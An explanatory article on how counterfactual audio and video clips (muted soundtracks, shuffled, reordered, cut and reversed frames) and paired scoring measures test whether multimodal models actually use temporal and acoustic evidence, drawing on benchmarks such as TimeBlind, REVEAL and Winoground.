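# Counterfactual audio and video clips for testing whether multimodal models use temporal and acoustic evidence

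## Clips with a known correct answer, and how a pair is scored

A counterfactual clip is an audio or video recording edited to change one piece of evidence, the cue, while altering the rest as little as possible. Researchers use such clips to test multimodal models, language models that take images, video or sound as input along with text. Because the editor knows what changed, they also know how the correct answer to a question about the clip should change. If a model's answer does not change accordingly, the model did not act on that cue.

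A man in a home video trips over some boards and hits the ground. With the original soundtrack, the right answer to "what do you hear?" includes an impact. If the soundtrack is muted, the right answer becomes "nothing", although the frames are unchanged. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on videos of falls and other accidents, with the prompt "Describe the audio you hear in this video." Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 100% of the originals and 13.4% of the muted copies. Its usual mistake was to describe sounds that fitted the picture.

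The scoring depended only on whether the model reported sound or silence, so a program that replied "a thud" to every video would also have scored 100% on the originals. Without the muted copies, the model's 100% would have looked like good audio understanding.

Ordinary recordings cannot distinguish that program from a model that processes the soundtrack. Dogs that bark on screen also bark on the soundtrack, dropped objects land with a noise, and moving mouths go with speech. A model can therefore reach the same correct answer from the sound, the picture, the wording of the question or its expectations. A prior is an expectation that a model has from training, before it processes the clip. A shortcut is a way of reaching the correct answer without using the cue under test. For example, guessing a thud from the sight of a fall is a shortcut that works because the prior (falling bodies make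 a noise) is nearly always true.

Test designers can try to remove shortcuts one question at a time. The question-writing instructions for *C$^3$PO* (2026), a benchmark for omni-modal models (models that take text, images, video and sound), rule out any question that can be answered without the sound, without the picture, or from common sense without either. They also ban words such as "narrator" and "discrepancy" from the question, presumably because such words hint at where to look. However, the writer makes these checks by reasoning about the question, and a model may find a shortcut that the writer missed.

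*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) points out that on several widely used video benchmarks, model scores hardly change with the number of frames, and a single frame is often enough to answer correctly. Questions that can be answered from one frame don't test whether a model uses temporal evidence.

### What a model receives

Models rarely receive every frame of a video. Software first picks a few at regular intervals, which is called frame sampling. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired video clips, reports that most models sample one frame per second by default. At that rate, a model receives ten of the 300 frames in a ten-second video recorded at 30 frames per second.

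In the usual design, an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, converts each sampled frame into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Each frame's tokens carry a position number or timestamp that marks the frame's place in the sequence. A separate audio encoder cuts the soundtrack into short slices and converts those into tokens, so sound generally reaches the model without the one-second gaps between frames.

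The gaps between sampled frames limit which events a test can use. At one frame per second, a bounce that lasts 0.3 seconds has a three in ten chance of appearing in a frame and can never appear in two, so the frames cannot show its direction. An event has to last a full second to be certain of appearing in one frame, and two seconds to be certain of appearing in two. The average TimeBlind clip runs 8.49 seconds, which gives eight or nine frames. Li and colleagues found that four models scored better at five frames per second than at one, but worse again at ten, so sparse sampling can account for only part of the errors.

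If a ten-second clip is played backwards, the sampler delivers almost the same ten images with different position numbers. Those numbers aren't needed to identify which objects appear, but a question about what happened first can depend on them entirely. Zhang and colleagues describe current practice as sampling frames and treating the video as a set of images, which by definition has no order.

A model may not receive the sound at all. Wen and colleagues also queried OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through an interface that passed on a video's picture but not its audio. They asked whether picture and sound were in step in a video of a man tripping over boards, whose soundtrack they had delayed by 2.39 seconds. GPT-5.5 replied that the impact sound lined up with the fall, and put any offset below about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This reply is a clear example of a model answering from a prior, but they left GPT-5.5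 out of their main comparison because it had received no audio.

### Minimal pairs and answer-changing edits

A minimal pair is two clips that differ only in the cue under test. An answer-changing edit is one that changes the correct answer to the question. If A(q, v) is the correct answer to question q about clip v, the two clips v₁ and v₂ must satisfy A(q, v₁) ≠ A(q, v₂). The question is worded identically for both clips, so nobody can tell from the question alone which answer to give.

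Ideally, the two clips in a pair differ only in the cue being tested, though real pairs meet this standard to varying degrees. Muting comes close because it removes all the sound and leaves the picture unchanged. Replacing the sound is less precise. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes 250 clips in which each video has another video's soundtrack, chosen so that written descriptions of the two have little in common. These clips test whether a model reports what is on the soundtrack or what the picture suggests. But the new track differs from the old one in loudness, recording quality and background as well as content, so a changed answer does not show which difference caused the change.

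Some pairs involve no editing. Li and colleagues had people film 57.7% of the TimeBlind videos to order, with the same people, props and camera angle and one difference in timing, such as a cup held briefly or for a long time. Another 24.0% came from the internet and 18.3% from simulation software. Strictly, these are minimal pairs rather than counterfactual clips, because nobody altered an existing recording. Filming a scene twice avoids the traces that an editor's cut can leave, but introduces small accidental differences in posture or light. To check how small, Li and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images by their content, to turn frames from each clip into numerical descriptions. They then averaged the descriptions over each clip and compared the averages. Mean similarity within a pair was 0.971, where 1 would mean identical. Averaging discards the order of the frames,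 which suits this check because the order of events is often what should differ within a pair.

### Earlier paired tests

The idea is older than models that take video. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a program could often answer correctly on the main public test set, VQA, without seeing the photographs. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, and answering "tennis" to every question that began "What sport is" was right 41% of the time.

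Goyal and colleagues added a second photograph for each question. Paid online workers looked at 24 pictures similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that uses only the question must then get at least one of the two wrong. Answers have to be balanced for each question, not just across the whole set, because a question's wording can predict its answer. The answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. An earlier group had asked people to alter clipart scenes until the answer changed, which is closer to a counterfactual clip. Goyal and colleagues used a second photograph instead because real images could not be edited that precisely at the time.

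The best system tested, trained on the old questions, scored 60.4% on those and 54.2% on the balanced ones. The drop was modest partly because the scoring still gave credit for each answer separately. A model with no access to the images still scored 41.4% on the balanced questions.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to text and changed the scoring. They edited test items from ten language datasets slightly, typically in ways that changed the correct answer. In one item, a woman's career followed a normal course "once she was picked" as an astronaut, and changing "once" to "before" reversed the order of two events. Their measure, contrast consistency, credits a model only if it gets every item in such a cluster right. They distinguish these sets sharply from adversarial examples, where an attacker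 tries to change the model's answer while the correct one stays the same.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the paired design to models that match images with captions. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Its strictest measure, the group score, counts an item as correct only if the model gets every combination right. It uses this score because earlier work on paired sentences had found that scoring the two sentences separately overestimates models. None of the models tested did much better than chance.

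For a later video version, Zhang and colleagues collected 500 pairs of short natural clips in which the same events happen in opposite orders. For example, a man eats and then watches television in one clip, and watches television and then eats in the other. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 55,000 questions. For still images, *NaturalBench* (2024) added a second question to each pair, with the correct answers for the two images reversed. TimeBlind uses the same layout for video.

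### Scoring two clips and two questions

A TimeBlind instance consists of two clips and two questions. In one example a girl walks through a park, gradually speeding up in clip 1 and gradually slowing down in clip 2. The answer key, the list of correct answers, looks like this:

| | "Does the girl gradually speed up?" | "Does the girl gradually slow down?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 (she speeds up) | yes | no |
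| Clip 2 (she slows down) | no | yes |

The answers flip along each row and down each column. The model receives one clip and one question at a time, so the instance takes four separate trials, and it never gets to compare the clips. Half of the questions in the benchmark are yes/no questions like these, and the other half offer two options. Li and colleagues compute four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of single trials with the correct answer.
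- Question accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for both clips.
- Video accuracy is the share of clips for which the model answers both questions correctly.
- Instance accuracy is the share of instances with all four trials correct.

Question accuracy is another name for pair accuracy, in which a model answers one question about two clips and gets credit only if both answers are right. *Minimal Video Pairs* uses the same rule, and *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) calls it pair consistency.

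The chance levels assume that each answer is a fair coin flip, which is correct half the time. Two answers are both correct with probability ½ × ½, or 25%, which is the chance level for question accuracy and for video accuracy. Four answers are all correct with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. The table compares coin flipping with some other ways to answer without evidence, or with only half of it.

| How the answers come about | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Video accuracy | Instance accuracy |
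|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin on every trial | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Yes" every time | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, whatever the clip | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| First question always right, "yes" to the second every time | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One arbitrary verdict per clip, and both answers follow from it | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A model that always answers "yes" is right on two of the four trials, so its plain accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip would average. Its pair accuracy is zero, because "yes" is wrong for one of the clips on each question. Any model that answers each question the same way for both clips also gets zero. Video accuracy is more lenient, because a model can score 50% without any clip by treating "speed up" and "slow down" as opposites.

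Most biased models say "yes" more than half the time but not always. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p regardless of the clip. Passing a question requires one "yes" and one "no" in the right places, which has probability p(1 − p), and passing an instance has probability p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.5 these are the 25% and 6.25% above. At p = 0.9 they fall to 9% and 0.8%, while accuracy stays at exactly 50%. This is why models that rely solely on biases score below random performance on paired tests, as Krojer and colleagues note. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which scored 47.3% on accuracy, 9.4% on question accuracy and 1.5% on instance accuracy when given the questions without video. With one random frame per clip, instance accuracy rose to 4.5%, still below the 6.25% expected from random guessing.

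The 6.25% figure assumes four independent guesses, but a model can score higher without using speed at all, as the last row of the table shows. If brightness varied at random from clip to clip, a model that called every brightly lit clip "speeding up" and every dim one "slowing down", and answered both questions accordingly, would pass 25% of instances. An instance accuracy of 15 or 20% is therefore weaker evidence of temporal understanding than its distance from 6.25% suggests.

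Chance levels also depend on the format, so scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. In Winoground, a model gives each image and caption a matching score, and testers compare the scores. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) puts chance for the group score at 1/6, well above the 1/16 for four independent two-way guesses, although both require every answer to be right. Chance is higher in Winoground because the comparisons use the same four scores. The two correct matches must score highest, and there are six ways to choose the top two out of four. An open-ended prompt such as "describe the audio" has no coin-flip baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 100% on the original clips and 13.4% on the counterfactual ones average 56.7%, but its pair accuracy is 13.4% because it got every original right.

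### What a pass and a failure license

If a model answers correctly for both clips in many pairs, its answers depend on something that differs between the clips. Random guessing between two answers gets both clips right in about one pair in four, and in ten pairs in a row about once in a million tries. However, the difference the model uses may not be the one the pair is meant to test. For example, a muted track is perfectly silent, while a real recording of a quiet room has hiss and hum, so a model could detect the mute without being good at noticing that an expected sound is missing. Control edits, which alter a clip by a similar amount but leave the correct answer unchanged, are meant to catch this. Gardner and colleagues claim only "negative predictive power" for their contrast sets, meaning that the sets can reveal that a model goes wrong near a test item but can't confirm that it gets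 things right there, because nobody can write out every nearby case.

Pair accuracy does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. The model may give the same answer for both clips, so the edit did not change its answer. Or it may swap the two correct answers, which shows that it responded to the clips but misjudged them. When only two answers are possible, the published measures can separate these failures, because the share of pairs with the same answer twice equals 2 × (accuracy − question accuracy).

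On TimeBlind, GPT-5 was right on 77.3% of individual answers and on both clips for 58.5% of questions, which means it gave the same answer to both clips on 37.6% of questions and got both wrong on another 3.9%. LLaVA-Video, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 57.8% and 18.1%, so it gave the same answer to both clips on 79.4% of questions. If errors on the two clips were independent, the same accuracy would produce identical answers on 35% of questions for GPT-5 and 49% for LLaVA-Video. LLaVA-Video therefore has a strong tendency to repeat one answer per question, whereas GPT-5's errors look much more like independent mistakes. A mix of easy and hard questions would lower the expected 35% somewhat, so GPT-5 may repeat answers a little more than this comparison suggests.

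The gap between GPT-5's accuracy (77.3%) and its instance accuracy (46.3%) is poor evidence of shortcuts on its own, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign of them. Four independent trials, each with a 77.3% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time, which is lower than GPT-5's instance accuracy.

Neither form of failure shows why the model failed. The sampler may have skipped the event, the interface may have dropped the sound, the model may have registered the cue but answered from its prior, it may have misread the question, or the answer key may be wrong. The edit determines the correct answer, but not what the model used to produce its own. When Gemini 3.1 Pro described a sound for a silent video, the muted track showed that the description was false, but not whether it came from the sight of the fall or from the prompt, which asked for "the audio you hear" and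 so implied that there was some.

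## Shuffled frames, reordered segments and removed frames

An editor can change the temporal evidence in an existing video by reordering or deleting frames. What reordering can test depends on the length of the pieces moved.

A cooking video might show someone cutting vegetables, cooking them and serving them. Shuffling the individual frames mixes the three actions, so the finished plate might appear first, then the knife, the pan and the knife again. No action clearly comes last, and the shuffled video has no correct order of events. Testers keep the original answer key and measure how far accuracy falls, which shows whether the questions needed order. Moving whole segments instead keeps each action intact. "Cut, cook, serve" can become "cut, serve, cook", and the new clip has its own correct order.

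| Question | Original clip | Reordered clip | A model that recites the usual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the first action? | cut | cut | right on both |
| What is the last action? | serve | cook | right, then wrong |
| In what order do the actions appear? | cut, cook, serve | cut, serve, cook | right, then wrong |

This edit is answer-preserving for the first question, meaning the same answer is still correct, and a model can still get that answer from the recipe. Three segments can be reordered in five ways, one of which leaves the first action in place. A test set built by random reordering will therefore contain some questions that a model can answer without using the video's order.

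The difference between shuffling and reordering disappears when a model receives very few frames. If a clip shows three actions and the sampler passes on one frame for each, shuffling the frames is the same as reordering the segments, so the original answer key is wrong for some questions.

### Shuffled frames

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, shuffled the frames of videos from existing benchmarks and tested two sizes of the open model LLaVA-OneVision on them. Both sizes kept over 82% of their original accuracy on every benchmark. The paper's text mentions nine benchmarks, but its list of ratios has eight. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter version, and the last column is the product of the first two.

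| Benchmark | Accuracy, original order | Share kept after shuffling | Implied accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 51.9% | 104.4% | 54.2% |
| VideoVista | 73.0% | 100.1% | 73.1% |
| EgoSchema | 60.1% | 99.4% | 59.7% |
| MVBench | 56.7% | 98.6% | 55.9% |
| TemporalBench | 60.5% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| MLVU | 63.2% | 96.6% | 61.0% |
| TempCompass | 64.1% | 86.4% | 55.4% |
| TVBench | 45.3% | 83.7% | 37.9% |

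Shuffling causes the largest losses on TempCompass and TVBench, both designed to test temporal understanding. So shuffling detects whether questions depend on frame order, and the questions on most of the other benchmarks depend little on it.

The "share kept" figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because a model that guesses also keeps part of its score. TemporalBench questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and a model that fell from 60.5% to pure guessing would still keep 83% of its accuracy. Comparing the loss with the model's lead over guessing is more informative. On TemporalBench, the lead was about 10.5 points and shuffling removed 1.7 of them. Shuffling can show very little when the lead is small. On *RSVideo*, a benchmark of drone and satellite videos (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), existing models average 29.0% on five-option questions. Guessing scores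 20%, so even a total loss of temporal information would lower accuracy by only nine points.

A training experiment by Ahn and colleagues also supports this conclusion. They fine-tuned the smaller LLaVA-OneVision on event-by-event descriptions of videos and had it write out the events before answering. Its score for listing four events in the right order rose from 23.0% to 41.7%. The same changes raised its scores on nine existing benchmarks by only 0.1 to 2.4 points, with a gain of 0.1 on TVBench. A model can evidently become much better at ordering events without scoring much higher on these benchmarks.

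None of this tells us whether a model ignores order. An unchanged score after shuffling has at least three explanations:

- The question may not need order. "What colour is the pan?" has the same answer in any arrangement.
- The frames may reveal the order by themselves. If the onions are raw in one frame and brown in another, anyone can work out which came earlier. Solving the question this way takes knowledge of cooking, and a person would do the same.
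- The model may treat the frames as an unordered set even when the question depends on their order.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out, with some answers lost to shuffling and others gained.

A further condition with no frames helps to narrow this down. Sadhu and Cooper's *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) used it to examine reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model during training for each answer that matches the key. They trained four open models and tested each with eight frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and with the question alone (the blind condition). One test set had 105 questions, each with four options and one correct answer, about computer-generated videos of colliding objects.

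Before training on similar questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.1% with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% blind. After training, it scored 41.9%, 42.9% and 27.6%, respectively. The trained model still did no better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones, and its blind score rose by 10.5 points, more than twice the 4.8-point gain with ordered frames. Viewed alone, the gain with ordered frames could be mistaken for better reasoning about video.

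The blind gain probably came from training the model to answer in the expected form. Without video, the untrained model scored 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable letter. Sadhu and Cooper list formatting as a possible cause, along with answer habits and inference from the wording. They can't separate these because they have no record of how many answers the scoring program could read.

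Across all their models, training recipes and test sets, Sadhu and Cooper computed 41 differences between ordered and shuffled accuracy, each with a 95% interval, and 38 of the intervals included zero. If order never made a difference, about two of the 41 would exclude zero by chance, which is close to the three that did. But the intervals are wide. The one around the 4.8-point gain runs from −5.6 to 15.1, so a set of 105 questions could easily miss an advantage of a few points from correct order. One smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did gain an advantage from ordered frames after training. Sadhu and Cooper caution that the comparison measures whether the presented order helps, which is narrower than temporal understanding, because states such as an object's position survive the shuffle.

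### Reordered segments

Reordering whole segments removes much of this ambiguity. The familiar order is then wrong, so a model that infers order from state changes or from how events usually unfold will answer incorrectly.

Ahn and colleagues took instructional videos with three to six labelled steps from two existing collections, MECD (534 videos) and HiREST (296). They gave each model a list of the steps, with words such as "then" removed because they hint at a position, and asked for the order in which the steps occur in the video. Then they shuffled the steps within each video and asked again. An answer counted as correct only if the whole order was right. The last column of the table gives the share of videos for which the model repeated its original answer, counting only videos that it got right in the original order and wrong in the new one.

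| Model and collection | Original order | New order | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MECD | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, HiREST | 35.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MECD | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HiREST | 25.3% | 2.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MECD | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HiREST | 26.7% | 2.7% | 78.2% |

Pair accuracy cannot be higher than the lower of the two scores, so here it is at most 2.7%. The last column rules out random guessing as the main cause of the errors. A three-step video has five wrong orders, so a model that picked among them at random would choose the original order 20% of the time. With four steps, there are 23 wrong orders, and the rate would be about 4%. The actual rates were 78 to 93%, so when the models were wrong, they had mostly kept the usual sequence.

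In the example that Ahn and colleagues print, about building a campfire, the question lists the steps in their usual order. A model that copied such a list would give the same answer as a model that relied on the usual order instead of the video. If every list were in the usual order, the models could not have copied it every time, because copying would have scored far more than 41% on the original videos. But the published description of the test doesn't say how the lists were arranged.

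The same study also tests models on events that have no usual order. Its benchmark, VECTOR, joins unrelated short clips into one video, for instance someone swimming followed by someone eating spaghetti. Models pick the events from a list of 20 candidates and put them in order. With four events, GPT-4o got the full order right in 80.0% of videos and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 78.0%, compared with 85% for people. With eight events, GPT-4o fell to 51.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 59.3%, while people scored 80%.

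GPT-4o could order four unrelated events in most videos but could almost never order the steps of a familiar task that had been rearranged. The model's expectations about the task may not explain this whole gap, because the joined clips of unrelated events are also easier to order. They have abrupt boundaries and very different contents, whereas the steps of a single task look alike, and GPT-4o scored only 41% on those steps even in their natural order. The drop from 41% to 2% when the same steps were rearranged is better evidence that expectations influence the model's answers.

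Weaker models have trouble ordering events even when a video contains fewer of them. With four events, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision identified 81% of them when order didn't count, but got the full order right in only 23.0% of videos. With eight events, it still identified 80%, but got the full order right in only 0.3% of videos.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, ran a multiple-choice version on newer models. Their benchmark, REVEAL, reorders the segments of cooking videos, much like the "cut, serve, cook" example above. The questions ask for the first action, the last action or the whole sequence. Each question has four options, including one that matches the order on screen and one that matches the usual recipe.

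People scored 94.9% on the reordered videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.1%. GPT-5-nano scored 24.5%, about the same as guessing, and four open models scored below chance, between 13.6% and 20.4%. A model that only had trouble perceiving the video would score near 25%. To score lower, it has to prefer a wrong option, most likely the recipe. Across three kinds of edited video (reordered, blank and unrelated to the question), the models chose the recipe in 56 to 70% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. People chose it in 2.6% of their errors.

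A viewer who sees food reach the table before it reaches the pan could take the cooking scene for a flashback and answer that the cooking came first. Sethuraman and colleagues ask for the order "as shown in the video" in the sequence questions, and the human score shows that people nearly always read the question as intended. The study has no score on the same cooking videos in their natural order, so we can't compute pair accuracy or tell how many errors come from failing to recognise a cooking step.

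### Removed steps

Removing a segment changes the correct answer in a different way, because the video no longer shows one of the actions. Suppose someone picks up an empty kettle, fills it at the tap and puts it on the stove, and an editor cuts the filling. A model that describes the person filling the kettle has reported an action that no frame shows. Sethuraman and colleagues made 100 such clips from first-person videos of daily activities and presented each one as complete. They treat a description of the missing step as a sign that the model relied on how such events usually go.

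They asked for a choice among four sequences of actions and for a one-sentence summary. The summary came with strict instructions to describe only visible actions and not to complete or guess missing steps.

People chose the correct sequence for 82% of the clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 70% and GPT-5-nano for 64%. With 100 clips, the 12-point gap between people and the best model is only just larger than sampling error would explain. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-235B reached 46%, and the smaller ones mostly scored between 25%, the score expected from guessing, and 40%.

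Scores were much lower on the summaries. People passed on 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 38%, GPT-5-nano on 32% and the best open model on 25%. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the summaries and was told to fail any that included information absent from a reference description, including a cause, an intention or a transition. "Someone makes tea" would fail, although most people would say it, so Gemini's 62% failure rate is not the rate at which it named the missing step. Sethuraman and colleagues do not report how many summaries named the removed action, and evaluating the argument about expectations requires that count.

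Even that count would need some care, because if the kettle is visibly full after the cut, a model can correctly infer that someone filled it. Reporting this breaks the instruction to report only what is visible, but the video does support the inference. As with shuffled frames, physical states carry information about events that the editor meant to hide. A cleaner test would remove steps that leave no trace, such as a wave of the hand.

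Another approach is to offer "cannot tell" as an answer and make it the correct one. Zhou and colleagues include an "insufficient evidence" option where a drone or satellite clip doesn't show enough to answer the question. REVEAL's extreme case replaces every frame of a video with black and keeps the usual questions about the first or last cooking action. People always chose the "cannot determine" option. GPT-5-nano chose it 56.8% of the time, and the four open models between 14 and 18%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 9.3% of the time when the blank video lasted 10 seconds and 1.0% when it lasted 45 seconds.

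The same Gemini model got 69.1% on the reordered videos, where it made good use of the frames. It relied on the recipe when the frames were blank. The question's wording, "the FIRST action performed in this video", encourages this, as the wording did with the muted clips. A score on blank input is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on a real video.

REVEAL also asks models whether a video has been tampered with. A question about shuffled frames has a correct answer here, because "Is anything out of order?" asks about the edit itself. The temporal edits included five-second shuffles, cuts of eight to ten seconds, mixed scenes and reversed playback. People detected 97% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6%, GPT-5-nano 9.3% and Qwen3-VL-235B 3.1%. For edits to the picture, such as a colour tint or a pasted-in car, the same models scored 91.3%, 78.8% and 68.4%.

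These scores are low even though one of the prompts gave "shuffled/duplicated frames, or abrupt cuts" as examples of what to look for, so a model that repeated the prompt would have passed. Because the scores cover only edited videos, they don't show how often a model would wrongly report an edit in an unedited video. This limitation matters most for the high scores on picture edits.

### When a cut falls between the sampled frames

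A cut can affect a model's answer only if it changes the frames the model receives. Suppose the sampler takes a frame every s seconds and an editor removes g seconds at a random point. If g is less than s, the cut misses every sampled frame with probability 1 − g/s. When that happens, the model receives almost the same frames from the original and edited clips, so giving the same answer for both is not an error.

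The table applies this to a 60-second video, using the frame counts from tests by Sadhu and Cooper (8), Ahn and colleagues (32) and Sethuraman and colleagues (64, for open models).

| Frames sampled | Spacing | Chance that a 0.5-second cut removes no sampled frame | Same, 2-second cut | Same, 8-second cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 s | 93% | 73% | 0% |
| 32 | 1.9 s | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 0.9 s | 47% | 0% | 0% |

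REVEAL's tampering test cuts at least eight seconds, which is enough to remove frames under any of these settings, but the cut may be hard for the model to notice when few frames are sampled. An eight-second cut leaves 52 seconds of video. With 64 frames, neighbouring frames are normally 0.8 seconds apart, while the two on either side of the cut are 8.8 seconds apart in the original video, an unusually large jump. With eight frames, the normal spacing is 6.5 seconds and the jump is 14.5 seconds, only about twice as large, which could pass for ordinary sampling in a video with much movement.

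Sampling is a form of frame removal. A model that receives one frame per second must infer what happened between frames, and in ordinary videos the expected action usually did happen. When the model fills in a step that was cut from an edited clip, it is making the same kind of inference, but the answer is wrong. Test builders should publish the number of frames each model received and the length of each cut, and should check that the sampled frames differ between the original and edited clips.

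### One picture spread over several frames

Two tests in REVEAL hide parts of the picture at each moment and show those parts at other moments. These answer-preserving edits test whether a model can combine information from different times.

In the first, a program divides each frame of an ordinary video into 128 vertical strips and replaces the frame with four copies, each showing 24 of the strips on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so all 128 appear within a short time. On questions about the order of events, people answered 95% correctly with the original videos and 92% with the masked ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, GPT-5-nano's from 57% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 45% to 6%.

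These scores come from a version with a "cannot determine" option. When the models had to choose one of the ordinary answers, Gemini scored 40% on the masked videos and GPT-5-nano 31%. A good part of the drop in Gemini's score therefore probably comes from choosing "cannot determine", which is reasonable if the frames it received didn't show enough to answer.

Open models may not have received the whole picture, because the masking multiplies the number of frames by four while the models still receive only 64. A 40-second video at 30 frames per second becomes 4,800 masked frames, of which the sampler would take every 75th. Each masked frame shows 24 of the 128 strips, so showing all of them takes six frames. If the six sets of strips repeat in a fixed cycle, the sampled frames contain only two of the sets, and the model never receives more than 38% of the picture's width. The human participants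 watched the whole video, and their eyes blended the rapidly changing strips into one image. This blending seems to matter, because human accuracy dropped to 20% with horizontal strips, although the video contained just as much of the scene.

Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the number of frames is a confounding factor, but point out that Gemini's performance still collapsed when it took in 24 frames per second. They also ran a simpler test in which sampling should play no part. They cut a still image into quarters and showed one per frame in a four-frame video. For comparison, they put the same quarters side by side in a single image. The questions required information from more than one quarter, for example to name two animals in opposite corners or to read a word that ran across the middle.

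| | Quarters one after another | Quarters in one image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

With only four frames, a sampler had none to skip, yet the models still lost 36 to 48 points when the quarters of the picture appeared in sequence. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that this also rules out unfamiliarity with the input as the sole cause, since an odd input should lower scores in both conditions. That argument is less convincing than the measured drop, because four quarters side by side nearly reproduce the original picture, which is a normal input, while a video that shows one corner at a time is not. If the models were only unused to the format, training on a few such videos should restore their scores quickly, which would help to separate the two explanations.

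## Reversed playback and pairs that differ only in motion

Playing a video backwards keeps every frame next to the same frames as before, so it avoids the jumps that cutting or reordering creates where separate moments meet. Only the direction of change differs. The editor doesn't have to cut, generate or match any pictures, which makes reversal the cleanest edit for testing temporal evidence. Backwards speech would immediately reveal the direction, so the soundtrack has to be removed, as Sethuraman and colleagues did for all of their reversed clips.

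For many questions, the correct answer for the reversed clip can be derived from the original answer. A door that opens in the original closes in the reversed clip. Left-to-right movement becomes right-to-left, speeding up becomes slowing down, and the first event becomes the last. This also works for overlapping events. If a tap and a fan start together and the tap stops first, then in reverse the fan starts first and both stop together. Reversal doesn't change counts or durations, so questions about them, such as how many times someone claps, can serve as controls whose answers should stay the same.

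Not every event has a usable opposite, as pouring and waving show.

| Original clip | Played backwards | Question about what happens | Can a viewer tell it is reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door opens | A door closes | "opening" becomes "closing" | often not |
| Someone pours water into a glass | Water rises from the glass into the jug | "filling" becomes "emptying", but no everyday verb fits what the person is doing | yes |
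| Someone waves | Someone waves | no change | no |

A tester can ask whether the glass in a pouring clip is filling or emptying, or whether the clip is running backwards, and both questions have a clear answer. Neither question suits a waving clip, because a reversed wave is still a wave. The hand moves right-left-right instead of left-right-left, and nothing on screen shows which version is the original.

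### Forward or backward?

Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, asked models to judge the direction of playback. Their benchmark, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH (AoT for "arrow of time"), has 212 three-second clips of everyday scenes, each played both ways, for 424 trials. The clips come from a 2023 experiment on human vision by Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa, in which ten people judged 360 clips in both directions. Matta and colleagues left out back-and-forth movements such as waving. The remaining clips show people, animals or vehicles moving forward, falling objects, explosions and other spreading motion, and hands taking material apart or putting it together.

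The prompt stated that a clip might play forward or backward and instructed each model to answer with one letter, F or B. People were right on 89.2% of the clips. Among the models, GPT-4.1 scored highest under the standard settings, at 60.1%. The open models scored between 49.3% and 52.1%, and guessing would score 50%.

These averages hide very different patterns of answers. Let f be the share of forward clips that a model gets right, and b the share of reversed clips. With equal numbers of clips in each direction, accuracy is (f + b)/2. Matta and colleagues also publish an F1 score for reversed clips, which combines the share of reversals a model finds with the share of its "backward" answers that are right. This score equals 2b/(2 + b − f). Solving the two equations gives the approximate values below.

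| | Forward clips right | Reversed clips right | Accuracy | Share of "forward" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 80% | 89.2% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 54% | 60.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 42% | 59.9% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 16% | 56.1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 16% | 52.6% | 87% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 22% | 83% | 52.1% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Qwen2-VL-7B answered "forward" every time. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an open model from Nvidia, tended to answer "reversed", probably because its training included about 30,000 pairs of forward and reversed clips.

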